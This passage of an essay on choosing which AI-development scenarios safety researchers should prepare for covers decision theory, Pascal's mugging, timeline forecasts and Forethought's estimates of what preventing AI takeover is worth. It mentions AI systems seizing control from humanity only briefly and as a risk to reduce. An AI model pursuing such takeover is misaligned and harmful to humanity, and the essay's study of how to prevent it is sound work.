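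A modest difference in how fast you can make progress can cancel the advantage of a world with a 50% chance of doom. On the logistic curve, the slope at a 10% chance is 0.09, so the 50% world is ahead by a factor of 2.8. If the two worlds are equally probable, a researcher who can make progress three times as fast in the safer one should plan for that one. The slope is at least 0.16 anywhere between 20% and 80%, so the argument gives very little reason to prefer a 50% world to a 30% one, though it is a good reason to avoid worlds where the outcome is nearly certain.

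His other point was that much work carries over between worlds, often including ideas, the people someone trains and the organisations they build. Suppose there are five different worlds, each 10% likely and each with an even chance of success. A project that helps in only one of them scores 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. A general project that helps half as much in any given world, but helps in all five, scores 0.0625. The commenter didn't think this consideration was usually decisive, and he added that the general work has to be neglected enough to produce something that ordinary machine learning research wouldn't. But it does mean that a specialist needs a better reason for choosing a world than that its outcome could easily go either way.

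### If the curve has a different shape

Shlegeris proposed the logistic curve only as a "maybe", and nobody has measured how safety research affects humanity's prospects. If every year of work added the same amount to the chance of success, the curve would be a straight line, leverage would be the same in every scenario, and researchers should work on the most likely one.

The argument for optimists holds for most curve shapes, because in a world with a 99% chance of success, all possible safety research can add only one percentage point. The argument for pessimists is shakier. In a world with a 1% chance, there are 99 points left to gain, and the work looks pointless only because the logistic curve is flat at the bottom.

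A different model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that safety depends on a single breakthrough, which each year of research has the same small chance of finding. If people will have done a years of research by the time it counts, and the breakthrough takes d years on average, the chance of success is

s = 1 − e^(−a/d),

and one more year adds about (1 − s)/d.

| World | Research done (years) | Average needed (years) | Chance of success | Gain from one more year |
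|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 22 | 99% | 0.05 points |
| Balanced | 100 | 144 | 50% | 0.35 points |
| Hard | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 points |
| Neglected | 1.5 | 144 | 1% | 0.7 points |

For the easy, balanced and hard worlds, the pattern is much like the logistic one. The neglected world has as low a chance of success as the hard world, but an extra year of work there does about 70 times as much good, because its chance is low only because hardly anyone has tried. On the logistic curve the two would have the same leverage, since the slope depends only on s. Before moving to a more hopeful scenario, a pessimist who puts a scenario's chance of success at 1% should therefore ask whether the chance is that low because the problem is hard or because few people have worked on it.

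A 50% chance of success can also be misleading. Suppose someone gives humanity a 50% chance if AGI turns out to be brain-like. They may think the outcome could go either way. Or they may think that half of such systems would be easy to control and the other half impossible, without knowing which kind will arrive. If the chance of success is 99% in half of the cases and 1% in the other half, the average is still 50%, but the slope is only about 0.01 in both halves, so research would make little difference in either. The remedy is to describe the scenario more narrowly until the chance of success no longer depends on something that research can't change.

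### Very small probabilities

The expected-value rule still applies at absurdly low probabilities. A scenario can become a million times less likely and still have the higher expected value, as long as the claimed leverage grows more than a millionfold. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a short dialogue about where this leads. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises in return to use magic powers from the "Seventh Dimension" to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion, and he values the wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which makes the expected gain 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

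Earlier in the conversation, Pascal had a better answer. He gave the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning 10 times the money, but thought a promise of 2,000 times the money much less credible. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. Pascal gets into trouble when he assigns the same probability to the mugger keeping any promise, however large. If he had found the promise twenty times less believable with each tenfold increase, each increase would have halved the value of the offer. You can judge a proposed research project the same way. If someone claims it will have 100 times the usual effect and you find that claim 200 times harder to believe, the project is worth half as much as an ordinary one.

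This answer works best against people who can make up the size of the reward. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Dylan Balfour has the mugger ask for a pint in a pub and rely only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action affects it. The stakes are then large whether or not the mugger is honest. Another answer is that keeping the money may carry an equally tiny chance of an equally large reward. That helps if the two chances are equal. But someone who has studied a problem for years usually has at least a slight reason to think their work is more likely to help than to harm, and when the stakes are vast enough, a slight reason is enough for the mugger's argument to work.

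Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why it's hard to find a good general rule for weighing probability against value in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their thought experiment, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with the probability reduced by another 0.1%, then keeps making offers on the same terms. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

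To avoid this, you have to refuse a swap somewhere or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough gain. A "timid" theory allows you to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. In a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. They show that every theory has to be reckless, timid or non-transitive, and they find all three unpalatable.

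Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues for something very close to recklessness. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him too, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

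One alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century and Bradley Monton more recently. If the threshold is one in a million, a 0.99-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion people counts for nothing, while a 1.01-in-a-million chance of sparing someone a headache counts for something. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept this kind of jump or let their choice between two gambles change when every prize in both grows by the same factor.

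Another difficulty with using a threshold is that a scenario with a 1% chance can be divided into 20,000 detailed versions, each with one chance in two million. If you ignore every version, you ignore the whole 1%. Nicholas Smith, another defender of neglecting small chances, argues that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so they must be free to treat anything close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would apply to the threshold itself, so you could also ignore chances slightly above it, and repeat this reasoning until you were ignoring everything.

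Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but you only live once, and nobody lives long enough to take many one-in-a-quadrillion gambles. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that if enough people make such choices, even very unlikely gambles will eventually succeed. This reply is weaker for AI safety, because a thousand researchers who prepare for brain-like AGI are all relying on the same event. If it never happens, all their preparation is wasted. Spreading people over many unrelated scenarios would come closer to the long series Wilkinson has in mind.

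An upper limit on how good an outcome can be would also stop the mugger, who could no longer make up for any probability, however small, by promising a larger prize. But if the total value in the world is limited, the worth of a further benefit depends on how much value there already is, including the value of lives that ended thousands of years ago. In principle, someone choosing between research projects might need to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

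Philosophers haven't settled the matter, and some doubt that they need to. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Christian Tarsney argues that rejecting fanaticism outright conflicts with very plausible principles, but suggests that people who dislike it can have incomplete preferences, which commit them neither to taking extreme gambles nor to refusing them. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. That seems a reasonable attitude for a researcher. The rule is useful for comparing a 5% scenario with a 60% one, but it isn't a good reason to spend a career on a scenario that wins only because someone has multiplied a one-in-a-trillion chance by the entire future of humanity.

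### Whose probability is tiny?

Critics of work on unlikely scenarios often run together the probability that the scenario happens and the probability that one person's work changes the result. Suppose you put a scenario at 16%. If it happens, there's a 10% chance that your project produces something useful, a 30% chance that developers then use it, and a 2% chance that using it makes the difference between disaster and safety. Altogether that's

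0.16 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one chance in 10,000. The scenario's improbability accounts for only a factor of six. The other three steps account for a factor of about 1,700, and researchers working on a scenario that everybody expects face steps like these as well. At 64%, the same project would still have only one chance in 2,600 of preventing a disaster. Someone who dismisses the work as a long shot because brain-like AGI is unlikely is complaining about a fairly small part of the problem.

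The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* compares long odds of this kind with voting, which people don't usually regard as giving in to a mugger. A voter has a tiny chance of deciding the result, but the election is certain to take place and somebody will win it. Similarly, a thousand researchers who each have a very small chance of making the difference can together have a substantial one, though less than a thousand times as large, because later researchers usually add less than the first.

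A small chance of averting a disaster is more worrying when it's small because the scenario is unlikely than when it's small because your work is unlikely to make the difference. Suppose one scenario has a 10% chance of happening, and your work has one chance in 100 million of averting the disaster if it does. A second scenario has one chance in a billion of happening, but your work would certainly avert the disaster. The expected value is the same. But nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion by thinking about how AI might develop, so the estimate for the second scenario could easily be a thousand times too high. Recruiting more people to work on the second scenario wouldn't help, because their combined chance of averting the disaster can't exceed the one-in-a-billion chance that the scenario happens.

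For the same reason, anyone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities has to say which probability they mean. If a threshold of one in 1,000 applies to each person's chance of making a difference, it rules out voting and nearly all safety research, including research on the scenario everyone considers most likely. If it applies to the probability of the scenario, it excludes the strangest scenarios but keeps the 5% and 16% ones, which is presumably what most people who propose such a threshold want. Here too, the scenario has to include every version in which the project would help.

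### Why the best-looking long shot disappoints

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for possible mistakes in his expected-value estimates, and they consider how far this would protect him from future muggers. Researchers need to make the same allowance even when nobody is trying to cheat them, because estimates of leverage contain errors, and a researcher who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

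Suppose you're considering twenty long shots, and a project on any of them would really be worth 1 unit. You can't see this, and have to estimate. One time in ten your estimate comes out at 10, and otherwise it comes out at 0, so on average it's exactly right. You're also considering a project on a familiar scenario that is worth 3, and you know enough about it to estimate that correctly. The chance that at least one long shot looks like a 10 is

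1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

So you'll almost always choose a long shot, believing it's more than three times as good as the familiar project, when it's really a third as good. The more long shots you consider, the more likely you are to make this mistake.

If every estimate were equally unreliable, the curse would matter less. You'd be disappointed by whatever you chose, but the project with the highest estimate would still be the best guess. The curse affects long shots more because people know less about them. *How much do you believe your results*, a forum discussion of noisy measurements, treats a result as the true quality plus a random error of uncertain size. One suggestion there is that the error may grow in proportion to the effect being measured. If leverage estimates behave this way, the highest ones are also the least accurate.

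To correct for this, you need some idea of how common really exceptional projects are. Go back to the researcher who gives brain-like AGI 5% and LLMs 64%, and who therefore needs nearly 13 times the leverage. Suppose there are 100 possible projects on brain-like AGI. One of them has 100 times the leverage of a typical LLM project, and the rest have the same leverage as a typical LLM project. The researcher recognises the exceptional one but also mistakes 5% of the ordinary ones for exceptional. About six projects will then appear to have a hundredfold advantage, and their real average is

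(100 + 5 × 1) / 6 = 17.5.

That's still above 13, so picking one of the six is still worthwhile, though much less so than it looked. If the researcher mistakes 10% of the ordinary projects for exceptional ones, eleven will look exceptional, their real average will be 10, and the LLM work is the better choice. A seemingly overwhelming case for the unlikely scenario can therefore depend on whether someone misjudges 5% or 10% of ordinary projects, and few researchers have any idea of their own error rate.

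Some of the selection happens before the researcher ranks any projects. People write about scenarios in which they think work would matter enormously, and rarely about those where they looked and found nothing to do. A newcomer who reads ten enthusiastic posts may be seeing the ten highest estimates out of several hundred. As with probabilities, it helps to get a second estimate of the winning project's leverage from someone who hasn't heard the first. In the example with twenty long shots, that second estimate would be 0 nine times out of ten. It has to be made from scratch, because someone who only checks the original argument may well repeat its mistake.

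## The calculation applied to early and late arrival of advanced AI

People have worked out this calculation most fully for the question of when advanced AI will arrive. A person's AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI with transformative effects arrives. Early and late arrival are rival scenarios, and much safety work suits one better than the other. In 2026 several researchers published estimates of probability, leverage or both, so anyone can redo the calculation and see which inputs determine the answer. Some forecast when AI will dramatically change the world, while others forecast the full automation of AI research and development (AI R&D), meaning AI that can improve AI without human researchers. Full automation of AI R&D would probably come first.

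### Broad timelines

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about risks to humanity's survival, argued in 2026 that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons is a version of the conciliatory argument about peers. Well-informed people from different fields disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, and anyone with a narrow range of dates has to assume that hardly any of them understand the question better.

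Ord's other reason is that forecasters have broad timelines. People think of Daniel Kokotajlo as a champion of early arrival, since he is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over its own development in that year. Ord examines Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Divided by US presidential term, his forecast put 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have ignored 65% of the distribution.

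*AI 2027* is an example of working on a scenario without expecting it. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. One of the co-authors later defended the choice of 2027, arguing that a scenario can reasonably fall anywhere between about the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast if the writers are open about it.

Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. But he suspects that people who work on AI risk already do this, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival.

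If transformative AI comes in 2035, the world will be very different by then. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no LLMs. Over another nine, a crash could wipe out today's leading AI companies, China could overtake the United States in chips, and unemployment could change what voters will accept. Work tailored to today's companies and politicians would lose much of its value, while slow projects such as founding a research field or training students would have time to produce results. In 2009, Ord helped start Giving What We Can, whose members give away part of their income. Seventeen years later more than 10,000 people had joined, and he reckons this achieved thousands of times as much as his own donations would have.

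His most useful example is writing another book, which he used to think he had no time for because a book needs about five years to have any real effect. Then he noticed that he gave transformative AI only a 20% chance of arriving in those five years. Even if the book would be worthless in that case, it keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

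The 80% doesn't account for leverage, which Ord treats separately. Suppose the alternative to the book is a quick project that helps whenever AI arrives. If leverage is the same in every scenario, the book has to do 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much good as the quick project when AI comes late, just to match it overall. If quick work does three times as much good when AI comes early, the quick project's expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the book has to do 1.4/0.8 = 1.75 times as much good when AI comes late. Plenty of books might still pass that test, but a 20% chance of being too late can reduce a book's value relative to quick work by much more than 20%.

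Ord's conclusion is mostly about the community's research portfolio, which he thinks should include a number of projects that need five or more years. This is a reason for some people to take on such projects, but not for everyone to slow down.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, agreed with much of this but replied that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should still focus on early arrival. He put the chance of full AI R&D automation at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. On those numbers, early arrival isn't very unlikely.

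He also thinks early arrival offers more leverage, partly because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later. It is easier to plan for, too, because less will have changed by then. A researcher preparing for 2028 can make a good guess at which companies and techniques will matter, but nobody can do that for 2040.

Greenblatt adds that early arrival is riskier and that most work does more good in riskier worlds, though he says this depends on his views about how large the risk is. On the logistic curve described earlier, extra risk raises leverage only until the chance of disaster reaches 50%. The curve therefore supports his claim if humanity's chance of avoiding disaster is 70% with late arrival and 50% with early arrival, but not if those chances are 30% and 2%. Greenblatt also expects people to think more practically about things that are close. This is plausible, but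 he offers it mostly as a point about psychology, and it would be hard to quantify.

His argument about transfer may be the most important. He expects work aimed at early arrival to stay fairly useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival seems to help less if AI comes early. This could settle the matter even with no difference in leverage. Take a researcher who gives early arrival only 25%. If the early project keeps 80% of its value when AI comes late, and the late project keeps 20% of its value when AI comes early, then

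- the early project is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85,
- the late project is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80.

So the researcher should prepare for the scenario they think is a third as likely. The 80% and 20% are illustrative. The late project would be the better choice if the early one kept less than about 73% of its value when AI comes late, or if the late one kept more than 40% of its value when AI comes early.

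Another reader of Ord's essay accepted broad timelines but denied that the field hedges well against early arrival. The reader thought too much effort goes into solving alignment, which is less likely to succeed the sooner AI arrives, and too little into gaining more time. People who study other problems, such as how society should use advanced AI, tend to assume that it will come late. The reader had seen almost no reports on those problems that asked how anyone would solve them if AI came early, and thought the best answer was to pause AI development. If this is right, the number of people who say they expect AI soon is a poor measure of how well prepared the field is, because their projects may not work on that schedule.

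Greenblatt was most sympathetic to a different objection, that perhaps much of the effort should go into making the future better beyond avoiding catastrophe, and that such work may do more good if AI comes late. He didn't accept either claim, but said he was very uncertain.

### What preventing a takeover is worth

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) examines that objection quantitatively. It compares three scenarios, in which AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and sets aside how likely each is.

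In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies develops advanced AI first, and better software drives a very rapid rise in capabilities. Governments have hardly adopted AI, no binding treaties exist, and the safety community has more money than it can usefully spend in time. In the 2035 scenario, AI at the 2026 level or better has had nearly a decade to spread through the economy, progress after automation is probably slower, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress is probably slower still, so people might have a long period in which to use human-level AI systems for safety work.

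Forethought separates two ways of helping. The first is to reduce the risk of AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain control from humanity against its interests. The second is to improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The values are

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover,

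trajectory impact = improvement in that future × probability of avoiding takeover.

People who argue for working on early arrival usually talk about how much they could reduce the risk. Under the first formula this isn't enough, because preventing a takeover is worth less if people then live under a dictator.

In the appendix, two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated how valuable the future would be without a takeover. They assumed for simplicity that nearly all the value lies in reaching something close to the best possible future, then multiplied the chances of getting past four obstacles to it. In each cell below, Mia's estimate comes first.

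| Chance that, without a takeover, | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| no other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| reflection and bargaining don't go badly wrong | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
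| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Each row assumes that the dangers in the rows above it haven't happened. The 2045 products come from multiplying the factors in the table. Forethought prints 0.14 for Mia, which seems to be a mistake, and 0.043 for Will. Correcting Mia's figure cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on her numbers from 93% to about 75%.

Mia explains the first row in some detail. In the 2027 scenario, China has a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, with a 50% chance that extreme concentration of power follows. The United States has an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup or something similar. That gives

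0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 ≈ 0.24,

which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. By 2035 the Chinese part of the risk has grown from 5 points to 15, while the American part has fallen from 19 points to between 5 and 6, because slower progress makes coups harder. By 2045 the Chinese part is larger again, which is a big part of why the middle scenario does best.

In the 2027 scenario, Will thinks a near-best future is about a fifth as likely as Mia does, but the choice between dates depends only on the ratio of each person's 2035 value to their 2027 value. That ratio is 0.27/0.21 ≈ 1.29 for Mia and 0.068/0.044 ≈ 1.54 for Will, so Forethought says the 2035 future is worth 30–50% more. If a researcher could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they'd need to cut it by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the early work to have more leverage.

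The 1.5 is too uncertain to base a career decision on, though it's still worth remembering to multiply the risk reduction by the value of what it saves. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of early futures, but in the table that row makes 2035 only 5% better than 2027 by Mia's estimates and 8% better by Will's. The last two rows together make it 25% better by Mia's estimates and 47% better by Will's. (Part of this still reflects concentration of power, since a hundred people could hold most of it without counting in the first row.) Mia calls the numbers in those rows "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about the last one. They also admit that 2027 might have come out highest if they had made the estimates on a different day.

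Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy people who can start immediately would achieve at least 50% more risk reduction in the early scenario, where skilled people are scarcer than money, so they should focus on that scenario. Funders should focus on advanced AI arriving closer to 2035. Nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years, but over a decade that money can build organisations and might later pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers working under human control.

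Forethought tentatively recommends that people who want to improve the future, rather than prevent a takeover, plan for advanced AI arriving around 2045. Takeover is probably less likely in that scenario, so their improvements are more likely to matter. They may also understand the problem better by then. But the safety community has friends inside the leading AI companies now, and it may have little influence over a government project in 2045, or a Chinese one. Forethought can't say which effect is larger.

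This comparison leaves out probability, which a researcher also has to account for. If a researcher gives the 2027 scenario a 15% probability and the 2035 scenario 45%, the early work has to reduce risk three times as much as the later work to make up for the probabilities, multiplied by 1.3 to 1.5 to make up for the value of the future. The total is about 4 to 4.5 times as much. If the scenarios were equally likely, 1.3 to 1.5 times as much would be enough.

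### Whether to get a master's degree

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?*, written for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), applies the same reasoning to a career decision. Someone is choosing between a master's in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, and starting an entry-level policy job straight away. The degree would make them 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their CV would matter more.

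The degree is only slightly better when Levin uses a distribution of dates for transformative AI, as Ord recommends. If the median date, say the end of 2033, is instead treated as a deadline, the options tie. The person gets seven years of work without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the effect with it, and 5 × 1.4 = 7.

People will make some of the most important decisions about AI before a powerful system arrives and some afterwards, including how to use it if they survive. Levin therefore stops treating its arrival as a deadline and instead asks how much of the total importance of these decisions falls in each period. Greenblatt endorsed rough figures of 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. This distribution is noticeably later than his forecast of AI capabilities.

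The last 40% is the same with or without the degree, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Taking the degree scores nothing before 2029 and then 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree comes out ahead by a little more.

Leverage reverses this. For much the same reasons as Greenblatt, Levin supposes that work before 2029 does three times as much good as work in 2029–2036, and that work after 2036 does a third as much. Multiplying importance by leverage gives

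- before 2029: 15 × 3 = 45,
- 2029–2032: 25 × 1 = 25,
- 2033–2036: 20 × 1 = 20,
- after 2036: 40 × 1/3 ≈ 13.

These add up to about 103, so the shares are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Levin calls this the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". Starting work now scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63. By this calculation, it's better to start immediately, even with weaker skills.

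Levin took the multipliers of 3 and 1/3 from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they may be totally wrong.

| Multiplier before 2029 | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 63 |
| 1 | 60 | 63 |
| 1.2 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 75 | 63 |
| 3 | 90 | 63 |

Skipping the degree is the better choice if early work does more than 1.2 times as much good as later work, so Levin's multiplier of 3 could be far too high without changing his answer. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the result, because the degree no longer matters by then.

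That cut-off is an assumption, and it removes 40% of the decision importance from the comparison. If the degree kept its effect after 2036, with the multiplier of 1/3 still in place, the early-arrival multiplier at which the verdict changes would rise from 1.2 to about 1.6. If the late years also had a multiplier of 1, it would rise to about 2.3. With Levin's multiplier of 3 and the original cut-off, the degree would have to make someone twice as effective, rather than 40% more effective, to break even.

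Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should get a master's, and he isn't sure that the field as a whole divides its effort badly. He adds that a degree is fairly flexible, since it remains useful if nothing dramatic happens before 2029. Research aimed specifically at late arrival is riskier, because more people will probably be working on the problem by then and because its usefulness depends on guessing what AI development will look like. So a researcher who chooses a slow project should prefer one, like a degree, that doesn't depend on predicting the details of the late scenario.

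### What late 2026 changed

Most of these estimates were made before a lot of new evidence came out. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) on tasks that are easy to measure. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

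Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028. Kokotajlo, a co-author, had the earliest forecast in August, with a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

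Other people changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Most people in AI safety still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

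Greenblatt has revised his forecasts in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged full automation within three years about half as likely as he had at the start of that year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, and called his guesses unstable. Even then, he seems to have been too cautious about the rest of the year. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

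Underestimates like this have been common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, and those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies. This is a reason to distrust a low probability of early arrival if it is based on the assumption that AI is usually overhyped.

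There are still reasons to expect later dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is messier than the tests, and that the tasks AI can reliably finish there have lengthened much more slowly than the forecasts predict. The objection also applies to METR's doubling, which concerns tasks that are easy to score. In July, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin added that a company might replace all its researchers with AI and find that progress only doubles, because it lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. Wiblin's own timelines had shortened by about a year, but he still saw a very real chance of a slower path lasting until the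 mid-2030s.

Before putting any of the new forecasts into the calculation, a researcher should check what they assume. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts suppose that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In August, the same project explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a researcher accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that assumption, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push it past 2027, the figure to plan with is

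0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, or 45%.

The new evidence makes the master's degree look worse. In Levin's figures, 60% of decision importance falls before 2037, and 15 of those 60 points fall before 2029. If just over two more points moved to before 2029, the degree would be the worse choice even with equal leverage in every year. Anyone whose estimate for 2027 and 2028 has risen noticeably since the autumn has probably passed that threshold.

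For research projects the effect is less obvious, because the early scenario has become more likely while the time left to prepare for it has shrunk. The end of 2027 was 23 months away when Forethought published its note, and in early December 2026 it is less than 13 months away. If the good a researcher can do is proportional to the time available, their leverage in that scenario has fallen by nearly half, and its probability would have to nearly double to keep the project equally worthwhile. A researcher who already has the right skills may well still find it worthwhile, but someone who needs a year to learn them can't help in that scenario, however likely it becomes.

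The new forecasts have also changed which scenario some people think unlikely. A year ago, a typical researcher preparing for 2027 was planning around a scenario they thought unlikely. Lifland and his colleagues now expect early arrival, absent a slowdown, and for anyone who agrees with them the unlikely scenario is 2035. Someone might give 60% to automation by the end of 2028 and 15% to a date around 2035. The later future may be worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much, so to be equally valuable, work on it would have to reduce takeover risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as work on early arrival. A researcher who can start tomorrow probably couldn't achieve that, but a funder with more money than anyone can spend in a year might.

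## Counting who already works on each scenario

Research on a problem has diminishing returns, because the first researchers can choose the best projects and later ones have to choose from what's left. The good that one more researcher can do, called the marginal value, therefore depends on how many already work on the problem. It can be tiny even when the problem is very important.

### How a field should divide its people

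Suppose a field has N researchers and several rival scenarios. Scenario i has probability pᵢ, and vᵢ is how much good a given amount of progress would do if the scenario happened. If xᵢ people prepare for it, they make f(xᵢ) of progress. The field wants to make

p₁v₁f(x₁) + p₂v₂f(x₂) + …

as large as possible, with the x's adding up to N. Moving one person from scenario 1 to scenario 2 loses about p₁v₁f′(x₁) and gains about p₂v₂f′(x₂), where f′ is the slope of f, or roughly the progress that one more person adds. As long as the gain is bigger than the loss, the field should keep moving people. It should stop when the marginal value pᵢvᵢf′(xᵢ) is the same for every scenario that has anyone working on it.

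To get actual numbers, you have to assume a shape for f. One convenient choice is the logarithm, f(x) = log x, which means that each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of progress. The slope of log x is 1/x, so the marginal value is pᵢvᵢ/xᵢ. Making this equal across scenarios gives

xᵢ = N × pᵢvᵢ / (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …).

Each scenario's share of the researchers is then proportional to its probability times the value of progress in it. If someone gives Byrnes's three routes to AGI probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and progress is equally valuable in all three, a field of 1,000 people should split 700, 250 and 50. If progress is three times as valuable in the 5% scenario, that scenario should get about 136 people.

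With linear returns, each person adds as much as the one before. Everybody should then work on the scenario with the highest probability times value, even if it wins by 51 to 49, and nobody needs to count heads. Other curves give other answers for the same three probabilities:

| Returns to extra people | 70% scenario | 25% scenario | 5% scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root (four times the people make twice the progress) | 883 | 113 | 5 |
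| Logarithmic (each doubling adds the same amount) | 700 | 250 | 50 |
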